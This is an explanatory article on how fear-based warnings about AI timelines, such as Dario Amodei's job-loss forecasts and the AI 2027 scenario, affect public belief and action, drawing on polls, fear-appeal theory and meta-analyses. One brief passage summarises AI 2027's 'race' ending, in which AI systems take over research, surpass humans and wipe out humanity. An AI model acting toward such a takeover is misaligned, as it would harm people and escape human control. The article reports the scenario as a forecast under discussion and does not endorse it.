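# How fear-based messages about AI timelines affect what people believe and do

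## Who warns the public about AI timelines, and how worried are people already?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a certain level of ability or have a certain effect on the world, such as "AI will push US unemployment above 10% within five years." Many timelines concern transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most of the jobs people now do. Researchers and investors make these forecasts for their own planning, and the public never hears about many of them. Those that do reach the public are often presented as warnings.

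A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to act against it. The pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are a familiar case. A timeline works as a fear appeal when the sender presents the danger as near, severe and personal, so that the hearer learns that something bad is coming soon, and coming for them. Plenty of timelines fall short of this. An economist who forecasts 6% unemployment in 2050 has given a timeline, but a distant and fairly mild one, and hardly anybody would lie awake over it. (Fear is also only half of the psychology. The other half is whether people think they can do anything about the danger.)

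### Who gives the warnings

The best-known warning about jobs comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In an interview published by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) on 28 May 2025, Amodei forecast that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. "I don't think this is on people's radar," he said. This threat is near, severe and personal for a 23-year-old with an office job. Amodei said "the first step is warn" and was open about wanting to alarm people into preparing.

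Amodei has since repeated the forecast in different words. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he expected AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, and thought AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one or two years off. "Disrupt" could mean much less than "wipe out", the phrase reporters used in 2025. By May 2026 he had softened the forecast, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). He now argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the remaining tenth, and that tenth grows to fill their day. In June he became more pessimistic again, suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Studies of how "the Amodei warning" affects people therefore need to specify which version they test.

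AI safety campaigners, who want measures to stop AI from causing a catastrophe, warn of something worse than unemployment. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) tells a story with dates, in which AI systems take over AI research and then surpass humans at every task during 2027. In one of its two endings, called "race", the AIs wipe out humanity. It opens with the prediction that the impact of superhuman AI will be "enormous, exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution", which is roughly the definition of transformative AI.

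The AI 2027 team would probably not call their scenario a fear appeal. They wrote that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. But they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures, and one of them, Thomas Larsen, had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Whatever the intention, readers saw a catastrophe scenario with a year in its title. In November 2025 the team added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that the year in the title had been their modal year (the single most likely one), while their medians (the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late) were somewhat later.

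Journalists add to these warnings as well as passing them on. In the 2025 Axios interview, the word "bloodbath" is the reporters' own and appears in none of their quotations from Amodei. They also wrote, in their own voice, "The public only realizes it when it's too late." Warnings no longer need to come from someone famous to reach a large audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported 142 million views on the social network X within about two days and a rush of calls in Congress for new rules. They also pointed out that better-known people, including Amodei, had given similar warnings for years to much less effect, and that many people suspect marketing when a company warns about its own product.

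### How far the experts disagree

The forecasts behind these warnings are at one end of a wide range. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sorts prominent views on jobs into three camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar work within roughly a decade. The "patient", including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades or more. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it destroys. The camps disagree largely about when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will replace lost ones.

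Economists are generally calmer than the alarmed camp. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. But they were very uncertain about the longer run. Under rapid progress, their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from about 45% to about 65%. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a model released in September 2026, US output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario and 32.4% higher in the extreme one. Unemployment exceeds its historical range only in the extreme scenario, which some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought was better read as a thought experiment. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to assess, and surveys of economists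 can't show whether they are reasonable. VandeHei and Allen quoted the head of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at over 10%.

US labour data do not yet match Amodei's forecast. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026, and job openings roughly matched the number of people out of work, as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026). Peter McCrory, the head of economics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory works for Amodei and had no obvious motive to undercut him. He did see weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, and Tawil cites a Stanford estimate from November 2025 of a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds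 in the most exposed jobs. Other economists dispute how much of this AI caused. The Miami Herald reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 layoffs in 2025 for which employers cited AI. That count could overstate AI's effect if employers blamed it for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it if they stopped hiring without announcing layoffs.

### How worried people are

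Americans were worried about AI well before the events of September 2026. Chapman University asks a national sample each year how afraid they are of various things, and it collected the 2026 data in the spring. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year. Both AI fears ranked above the fear of a loved one falling seriously ill or dying, which Tangermann (2026) described as cancer in the headline *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*.

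Autumn polls also found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% agreed with that statement. Concern varies somewhat by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

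Most people say they are worried about AI when asked, but that does not make it a leading political issue. Asking "how concerned are you about X?" brings X to mind, and "somewhat" is an easy answer. Open questions are a harsher test. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reported that AI had not reached voters' top twenty issues, and that at most 1% named AI in a Fox News poll from April 2026 that asked people to give their most important issue in their own words. Those figures predate Coxon's resignation and much of the fight over data centres, so AI may well have climbed since, but the gap between 73% and 1% is too big to put down to timing.

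Worry also doesn't mean that people share the warners' timelines. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and to its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic also used its economic model to estimate unemployment from the public's answers about what AI can do and how much people will use it. The typical respondent's beliefs implied unemployment of about 5% in 2030, well below Amodei's 10–20%. Only about one in ten held views that matched the extreme scenario.

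Staff and the public differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. A warning that convinced the public that AI will become more capable might therefore also lead them to expect higher unemployment, though a survey correlation can't establish that.

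Americans tend to worry less about what AI will do to them than about what it will do to society, which matters because a fear appeal is supposed to be personal. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cause job loss, the most common fear about AI in every state. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, while 44.6% were as afraid of being unemployed themselves, for any reason. The 2026 list shows the same pattern, with AI's effect on politics and the economy in the top ten and AI replacing workers only somewhere in the top 25. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people. When asked to choose between two opposing statements, 64% said it would undermine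 people's sense of purpose. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people are willing to use AI for everyday chores but uneasy about what it will do to society.

Many people do worry about how AI will affect them personally, however. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. The Miami Herald reported on a survey of 12,000 people worldwide by the consultancy Mercer, in which 40% of employees feared losing their jobs to AI, up from 28% in 2024. People seem to have accepted that the danger is severe more readily than that it will affect them personally, but the second belief may be catching up.

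### How a survey experiment works

Polls can't show whether the warnings caused any of this worry. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life barely changed between March and late September 2026, a period that included Coxon's post. The post may have had no effect, or it may have frightened people while something else, such as a useful new chatbot, reassured them. If the figure had jumped, layoffs or data centres could have been the cause as easily as the post. Comparing people who have read warnings with people who haven't doesn't settle the question either, because people who are already anxious may seek out warnings.

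Researchers get around this with a survey experiment, in which they show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare the answers. In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 people, a computer gives each person an even chance of reading a short version of Amodei's forecast or joining the control group, which reads something unrelated or nothing at all. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

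If 40% of the control group and 45% of the readers say they are worried, the estimated effect is five percentage points, which is a 12.5% increase rather than a 5% one. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift this difference by about two points, so the effect is probably real. With 200 in each group, chance would typically shift it by about five points, so the same result would be very weak evidence of an effect.

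Many questions are answered on a scale instead of with a yes or no, and different researchers use different scales. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary. The result is the standardised effect size, d. If readers average 4.3 on a seven-point scale of worry, the control group averages 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = (4.3 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When d is 0.2, a randomly chosen reader will be more worried than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

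Nearly every experiment on AI warnings has two limits. People in the control group have already seen headlines about AI, and many were worried before the survey, so the experiment measures the effect of one more warning. Researchers also usually ask their questions minutes after participants read the warning, and an effect may be gone by the following week.

Researchers also face the difficulty of choosing whether to measure stated attitudes, stated intentions or observed behaviour. A stated attitude is what people report thinking or feeling, for example that AI threatens jobs. A stated intention is what they say they will do, such as take a course within the year. Observed behaviour is what they did, which researchers can check in enrolment records or voting rolls rather than relying on self-reports. Stating an attitude or intention takes little effort, and people tend to overestimate what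 they will do. Actually taking a course requires time, money and an available place. A warning can easily change attitudes without changing behaviour, so a rise in worry is weak evidence that anyone has prepared.

The polls suggest that people's attitudes to AI don't always match their behaviour. Rainie and Anderson found that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The two figures come from different samples some months apart, but if both held for the same population, at least 29% of adults would use a large language model every week and also think AI was developing too fast.

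## How does a frightening message work on the person who hears it?

Many people worry about a danger and do nothing about it, and psychologists were trying to explain this long before AI became a common worry. Their early experiments gave contradictory results. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) describes some in which a more frightening message persuaded more people to accept its advice, some in which it persuaded fewer, and some in which the amount of fear made no difference. Psychologists then developed theories to predict when each result would occur.

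### From drives to protection motivation

The oldest theory treats fear as a drive, like hunger. Fear is unpleasant, so a frightened person looks for a way to stop it and learns to repeat whatever brings relief, which may be following the message's advice. But Shen and Dillard (2014) explain in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* that someone whose fear doesn't subside will try to get rid of it in other ways, such as denying the danger or avoiding the message.

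Psychologists disagreed about whether fear usually makes people accept a message's advice or stop listening. Boster and Mongeau express the disagreement with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose the correlation between how alarming a message is and how afraid people feel is 0.5, and the correlation between how afraid they feel and how far they accept the advice is 0.4. If the message affects acceptance only through fear, the correlation between alarm and acceptance should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Psychologists who thought that fear mostly makes people stop listening would agree about the 0.5 but make the second correlation −0.4, which gives −0.2. Irving Janis proposed a compromise in which acceptance rises with fear up to a moderate level and then falls, because people ignore a mild warning and defend themselves against a terrifying one. But Janis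 let the ideal amount of fear vary with the person, the topic and the situation, so a researcher who didn't know that amount beforehand could fit the curve to almost any result.

In 1970 Howard Leventhal suggested that a frightening message sets off two processes at once. People look for ways to deal with the danger, which he called danger control, and try to calm themselves down, which he called fear control. An office worker who hears that AI will take office jobs might look up which of their tasks AI can already do, mute the news, or do both. Leventhal thought the two processes could interfere with each other but didn't specify what determines which one dominates. Boster and Mongeau objected that the theory was therefore compatible with every possible result, and called it "unfalsifiable in principle".

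Ronald Rogers tried to be more exact. Rogers (1975), in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, named three things that a fear appeal has to convey: how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response would work. The hearer's beliefs about these multiply to give protection motivation, which is roughly the intention to protect oneself. Take a worker who, on a scale from 0 to 1, rates unemployment at 0.9 for badness, 0.8 for likelihood and 0.5 for how well retraining would prevent it. Their motivation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If they decide that retraining is useless, the last number falls to 0 and so does their motivation, however terrifying the forecast. (If the theory added the numbers instead, this hopeless worker would still be fairly motivated.)

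The 1975 theory left out whether people think they can follow the advice. A smoker can be sure that quitting prevents cancer and also sure that they can't quit. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 student smokers made-up essays with different accounts of how likely and serious smoking-related illness was, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to control their smoking. The revised theory therefore includes both response efficacy, the belief that the action would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can do it. Balla and Hagger (2024) explain in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* that it also includes the costs of acting and the rewards of carrying on as before. For an accountant thinking about retraining, the costs are fees and lost evenings, and the reward for doing nothing is keeping a career they like.

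### Witte's model, step by step

Communication researcher Kim Witte's extended parallel process model combines Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's list of beliefs. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Witte wanted to explain why fear appeals fail as well as why they succeed. She thought earlier theorists had lost sight of fear itself.

The hearer first judges the threat's severity (how bad it would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to reach them). Worthington's *Fear Appeals* (2021) uses the example of a warning about falls on icy pavements. A student in Florida may believe that such falls are dangerous but lose interest because they have no reason to expect one on a Florida campus. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) describes a real case. In 1988 US health officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon,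 a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but few people responded, because most thought that radon wasn't very serious and that their own homes had less of it than average.

If the threat seems real, the hearer judges whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). A student in Alaska might believe that ice cleats prevent falls but be unable to afford them. If the hearer feels able to cope with the threat, danger control dominates and they buy the cleats, or at least intend to. If the threat outweighs their confidence, fear control dominates and they stop thinking about ice. Witte calls the point where fear control takes over the critical point. As a warning gets scarier, someone with moderate confidence becomes more motivated up to the critical point, then gives up.

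Witte (1995) also proposed predicting which process will dominate by subtracting a person's total score on threat questions from their total score on efficacy questions. In one illustration, a person's four threat answers on a seven-point scale total 22 and their four efficacy answers total 7. The difference is −15, which predicts that this person will react defensively. Someone with the same threat score and an efficacy score of 23 gets +1, which predicts that they will act.

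In a pilot study, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them was small enough to be due to chance. Witte presented this as a preliminary illustration, which is fair for a study of that size. A deeper problem is that, in the studies, Witte first standardised the scores by measuring how far each person was above or below the group's average. This makes the typical difference zero, so around half of almost any group will be classed as "fear control", whether the group is terrified or only mildly concerned. In the pilot the split was 20 to 19. The formula can show who is more defensive than others in the group, but not the point at which fear makes people defensive.

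### How people defend themselves

Fear control covers several outwardly different reactions. One is avoidance, which means turning away from the subject, for instance by leaving the room when a colleague brings up AI. Witte measured it by asking students for their first instinct on reading a message about AIDS, with answers that ranged from wanting to think about AIDS to not wanting to. People may not realise they are avoiding something, so Witte also checked these answers against the thoughts participants listed and a test of what they remembered.

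Denial means refusing to believe in the danger ("AI will never do my job"). Minimising means accepting that the danger exists but playing it down ("a few jobs will go, and not for decades"). Researchers often blur the two. Witte measures minimising by asking whether the message was "exaggerated" or "overblown", while Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, measure denial by asking whether the information "has been exaggerated". They measure excuses separately, by asking how much people agree that, for example, doctors will find a cure.

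People can also attack the source, for example by saying that a chief executive is only trying to sell a product. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified aggression towards the communicator as a defensive reaction in 1953. Witte had no separate scale for it, but researchers can ask people how honest they find the source and compare readers' answers with a control group's. Reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed, doesn't require a low opinion of the source. A patient may trust their doctor and still resent the doctor's attempt to scare them. Witte measured reactance by asking readers whether the message had tried to manipulate their feelings.

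None of these questions can separate a defensive reaction from honest disagreement. A smoker who calls a warning about lung cancer exaggerated is probably being defensive, because the danger is well established. But someone who says the same about a forecast of 20% unemployment may simply agree with most economists, and someone who feels manipulated by an AI company's warning may have good reason to.

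### One warning in four versions

Suppose a researcher tests Witte's model on a 26-year-old insurance claims handler. The researcher invents a warning that office jobs will vanish within three years, and varies the threat and the efficacy separately.

| Version | Text of the warning | Response that Witte would expect |
|---|---|---|
| High threat, high efficacy | "Most office jobs will vanish within three years, and claims handlers like you will be among the first to go. Many will be out of work for a year or more. Our free twelve-week evening course trains claims handlers to inspect damaged buildings. Nine in ten of last year's students now do this work, and most had no experience." | Danger control: signs up for the course |
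| High threat, low efficacy | "Most office jobs will vanish within three years, and claims handlers like you will be among the first to go. Many will be out of work for a year or more. Retraining takes years, few people finish, and nobody knows which jobs will last." | Fear control: avoids the subject, calls the forecast hype, or gets angry with whoever sent it |
| Low threat, high efficacy | "Some office jobs will vanish within three years, mostly in data entry at a few large firms. Nearly everyone affected will move to another post with the same employer. Our free twelve-week evening course trains claims handlers to inspect damaged buildings. Nine in ten of last year's students now do this work, and most had no experience." | Hardly any: may agree that the course sounds good, and forgets about it |
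| Low threat, low efficacy | "Some office jobs will vanish within three years, mostly in data entry at a few large firms. Nearly everyone affected will move to another post with the same employer. Retraining takes years, few people finish, and nobody knows which jobs will last." | Hardly any |

The words "like you" raise perceived susceptibility. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, give a similar example from a study of breast cancer messages. One version stated that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, and another added "You also run that risk!" Giving the course's success rate raises response efficacy, and mentioning students who started with no experience raises self-efficacy.

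Witte's distinctive prediction is that the course should matter much more when the threat is high. Imagine that 3% of people sign up after reading either low-threat version, 12% after the high-threat version with the course, and 2% after the high-threat version without it (they would have to find a course themselves). The course then adds ten percentage points under high threat and nothing under low threat, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. If the effects of threat and efficacy simply added up, the course would raise sign-ups by about the same amount in both cases. With four equal groups, a researcher needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size, so a small experiment that finds no interaction is weak evidence against Witte.

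A real warning may also include no advice on what to do. Witte expects people who hear such a warning to rely on past experience. For example, a claims handler who has already changed careers once might respond by looking for a course, while a colleague who failed at retraining might avoid thinking about it.

### Why AI is a hard case

Much of the research behind these theories concerns health, where the advice is often a specific action one person can take, such as getting a vaccination. Advice about AI is often vague, like "be adaptable" or "learn to use AI". In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) varied how much fear people felt about tetanus and whether they received a specific plan for getting an injection. Fear improved attitudes and strengthened intentions, but significantly more people got the injection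 if they had a plan. Some fear was necessary, but more fear didn't increase the number who got the injection. Advice like "learn to use AI" might therefore leave people intending to act but not acting.

It is also unclear which skills will last, and the warning adds to this doubt. Quitting smoking works just as well however deadly lung cancer is. But if AI will soon do most human jobs, it may also do the job that a training course prepares someone for. A more alarming timeline will therefore tend to raise the perceived threat and lower response efficacy, the combination that Witte expects to produce defensive reactions. This also makes the first version in the table hard to write honestly, since anyone who believes the three-year forecast should wonder whether building inspectors will still have jobs in year four.

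This complicates experiments too. Amodei's softened forecast of May 2026 is less threatening than his 2025 one, but it also gives people something to aim for, the part of a job that AI can't do. If people reacted differently to the two forecasts, a researcher couldn't tell whether the weaker threat or the added goal was responsible.

Some of the dangers need a mostly collective remedy. Learning new skills won't protect anyone from an AI catastrophe, so campaigners ask people to support new laws. Response efficacy then requires believing both that the law would work and that one person's letter or vote would help to bring it about. Someone can be confident that the law would work but think it absurd that their own letter or vote would help.

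Witte's example of a collective danger is nuclear power, which people find dreadful and poorly understood, as many find AI. Witte expects people who live beside a reactor to engage in fear control, and counts angry protests as one form of it. But protesters might get the reactor closed, which would remove the danger. If a campaigner warns about AI and asks people to march, marching is surely danger control, however angry the marchers are. To classify a protest, researchers would need to know what the protesters hope to achieve.

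Witte suggests telling people who are already frightened, as many Americans are about AI, what works against the threat and that they can do it, since more warnings about the threat won't help them. Witte cites a poll of people near two French nuclear power stations in which 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, and 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

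### Objections to the model

Witte's model doesn't specify in advance how much fear is too much. Witte thinks that the critical point probably depends on the topic, the audience and the individual. A defender of the model can say that people who acted on a warning were below the critical point and that those who didn't were above it. Boster and Mongeau made the same complaint about Leventhal's model. Witte's is less open to it, because researchers can measure people's beliefs about threat and efficacy separately and then check whether these predict what people do. But researchers seldom test the whole process. Balla and Hagger find that most tests of protection motivation theory, on which Witte drew, cover only a core set of beliefs and leave out defensive reactions. Most also rely on self-reported behaviour.

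Researchers often don't check whether anyone was afraid. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that only 71 of the 248 studies they reviewed measured fear directly. This is a serious omission because a message meant to frighten people may not. Shen and Dillard describe a study of public service announcements about AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals produced fear, and almost all of them changed at least two emotions. They also point out that Witte's theory is partly about how one person's fear rises and then falls, while the usual experiment measures each person's fear once and compares different people. When they reanalysed a flu vaccination study that had tracked fear over time, the rise and fall of fear predicted how persuaded people were.

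The half of the model about fear control has done worse than the half about danger control. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students twice about social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their predictions about danger control held and their predictions about fear control didn't. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 230 adults, mostly in Mexico, to versions of a Red Cross health course with or without advice on how to change their habits. The versions made no detectable difference to people's intentions, although the study was only large enough to find a medium-sized effect. People who felt more able to act also scored higher on denial, the opposite of what Witte would expect. The same paper mentions a four-country study of cigarette labels in which smokers who showed more reactance were slightly more likely to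 try to quit. (Perhaps a label has to bother a smoker before it can do either.)

The interaction in the four-version example is also in doubt. Shen and Dillard report that most pooled analyses find that threat and efficacy each help, but not that the effect of one depends on the other. The exception is a 2013 analysis which, according to *Reactions to threatening health messages*, found that threat worked only when efficacy was high.

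De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, argue for a rival theory in which defensive thinking helps persuasion rather than getting in its way. In their stage model, people who feel at risk of serious harm want to be safe, and they first look for holes in the claim that they are in danger. If they can't find any, the same wish makes them hope that the advice is good, so they read it generously. Das, de Wit and Stroebe (2003), in *Fear Appeals Motivate Acceptance of Action Recommendations*, tested this part of the theory in three experiments. They found that frightened people thought about the advice favourably and were more persuaded by it, whether the arguments for it were strong or weak. De Hoog and colleagues then pooled many studies and found results broadly consistent with the theory, though much of this work comes from the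 same small group of researchers.

The stage model also separates the two parts of threat. Severity should mainly change attitudes, while susceptibility should mainly change intentions and behaviour. Americans tend to expect AI to harm society more than they expect it to harm them, so on this theory warnings could change their opinions much more than their actions. When a warning does make people feel personally at risk, Witte worries that they will reject good advice, whereas De Hoog and colleagues give reason to worry that they will accept bad advice. For example, a frightened claims handler might pay for an "AI-proof career" course without asking whether any of its graduates found work.

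## How well do fear appeals work, and when do they fail?

Researchers have tested fear appeals in hundreds of experiments, and the results vary enough that both supporters and critics can easily find studies to cite. Several teams have combined results from these experiments in meta-analyses, which convert each result to a common scale, such as the standardised effect size d, and average them, giving more weight to more precise studies. Most of the teams find that fear appeals have a modest effect in the intended direction. The teams disagree about how these messages affect people who doubt they can do anything about the danger, a group that probably includes many who hear warnings about AI.

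### The average effect

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones did. As Witte's model predicts, they changed behaviour most when paired with strong efficacy messages and provoked the most defensiveness when paired with weak ones. Statements that the recommended action works improved attitudes by d = 0.28, intentions by 0.34 and behaviour by 0.26, each based on 11 to 24 studies. But Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that Witte and Allen tested the combination of threat and efficacy with an ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis. Witte and Allen also classed a message as high in efficacy if it addressed either response efficacy or self-efficacy, so their result can't show which of the two matters.

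In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled a much larger set of studies, with 248 samples from 127 articles and 27,372 participants. In each study, the experimenters gave some people a frightening message and others a milder message, a neutral one or none. The team combined each sample's results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure, and the average was d = 0.29. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.22 to 0.35.

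An effect of 0.29 means that a random person who got the frightening message will score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. For a yes-or-no action, the team's conversion formula implies that if 10% of the comparison group act, about 16% of those who got the message will. If the action were vaccination, a health agency would welcome the six extra vaccinations per hundred people, but 84 would still be unvaccinated.

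The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation (d = 1.00), while attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the same samples moved by 0.30 standard deviations.

Results also varied a lot between samples, and the team calculated that chance explained only about 15% of the variation. A rough calculation from their figures puts the standard deviation of the true effects at nearly 0.5, which would mean about a quarter of them were below zero. Bigsby and Albarracín found much less variation in a set that included many of the same studies, so a quarter may be too high.

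### Does fear work on people who feel helpless?

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that fear appeals need efficacy statements, which reassure people about what they can do. In the weak version, a fear appeal without such a statement has less effect. In the strong version, it backfires, leaving people less inclined to act than if they had seen a milder message or none. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 whose messages didn't, which fits the weak version and contradicts the strong one. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

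*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria. It included only experiments that tested every combination of threat and efficacy levels and measured behaviour. Only six qualified. As Witte predicted, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarises a 2018 argument by Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If they are right, frightening pictures on cigarette packets do little for most smokers.

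The two analyses can differ partly because people may have high efficacy even when a message has no efficacy statement. Most drivers who see a film about a fatal crash already know that seat belts work and how to fasten one. The 154 samples without an efficacy statement probably include many people who already felt able to act, and these people would raise the average. In experiments that vary efficacy, researchers sometimes lower it on purpose. Smalec and Klingle (2000) urged people with bulimia to seek help, but told some of them, "It will probably be pretty difficult to admit to some stranger." Bigsby and Albarracín separated discouraging messages like this from those that simply left self-efficacy out. The discouraging messages had an average effect of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, though there were only ten comparisons.

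The teams also measured different outcomes. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues combined it with attitudes and intentions. Both teams could be right if a frightening message makes people who feel helpless more worried and more willing to act, but doesn't get them to act. Six studies may also be too few to detect an effect as small as 0.21, so threat could have had a small effect even when efficacy was low.

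Two experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data show how hard it is to tell whether fear appeals backfire when efficacy is low. Chu (1966) tested a frightening message at three levels of efficacy, with over 200 people at each. Its effect on behaviour was 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high, so the message worked even at low efficacy, though much better at high efficacy. Smalec and Klingle found an effect of −0.60 with a discouraging text and 1.40 with an encouraging one. The negative effect looks like a backfire, but each comparison had only 22 people, so chance could easily have produced it.

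The two sides disagree less about advice, and Moussaoui and colleagues describe a general consensus that telling people how to cope with a threat helps. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons that varied the efficacy information within a fear appeal. The more encouraging version was more effective by 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. Some of the comparison groups had read discouraging information, so adding advice to a message that has none may help less. Even so, once a message is frightening, good advice seems to add more than further fear would.

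Fear appeals do seem to backfire occasionally. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Nyhan and colleagues found that images of sick children strengthened people's belief in the false link between vaccines and autism. In one study reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024), Chinese adults who saw Covid-19 posters with fear appeals were less willing to get vaccinated than those who saw posters without them. Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion is about averages over groups of studies, which can be positive even if some people react badly. Their only subgroup with a negative average was messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning or, for some young men, reckless driving. That average was −0.11, and the confidence interval included zero.

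### When the effect is larger

The most useful thing for a fear appeal to tell people seems to be that the recommended action works. Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting only intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 for fear appeals that said the action works and 0.18 for those that didn't say whether it does. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). Witte and Rogers each expected people to need to believe both that the action works and that they can do it.

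This result may reflect the statements used more than the importance of self-efficacy, since telling people "You can easily do this" may not make them more confident. The evidence is thin, because only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis varied self-efficacy information on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín also report a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, who classified interventions by the beliefs they had actually changed. Interventions that raised only response efficacy had an extra effect of 0.38 (eight studies), while those that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an extra effect of 0.98 (seven studies). Not all of these were fear appeals, but the results suggest that self-efficacy matters a great deal when an intervention does raise it, for example by teaching people the skill.

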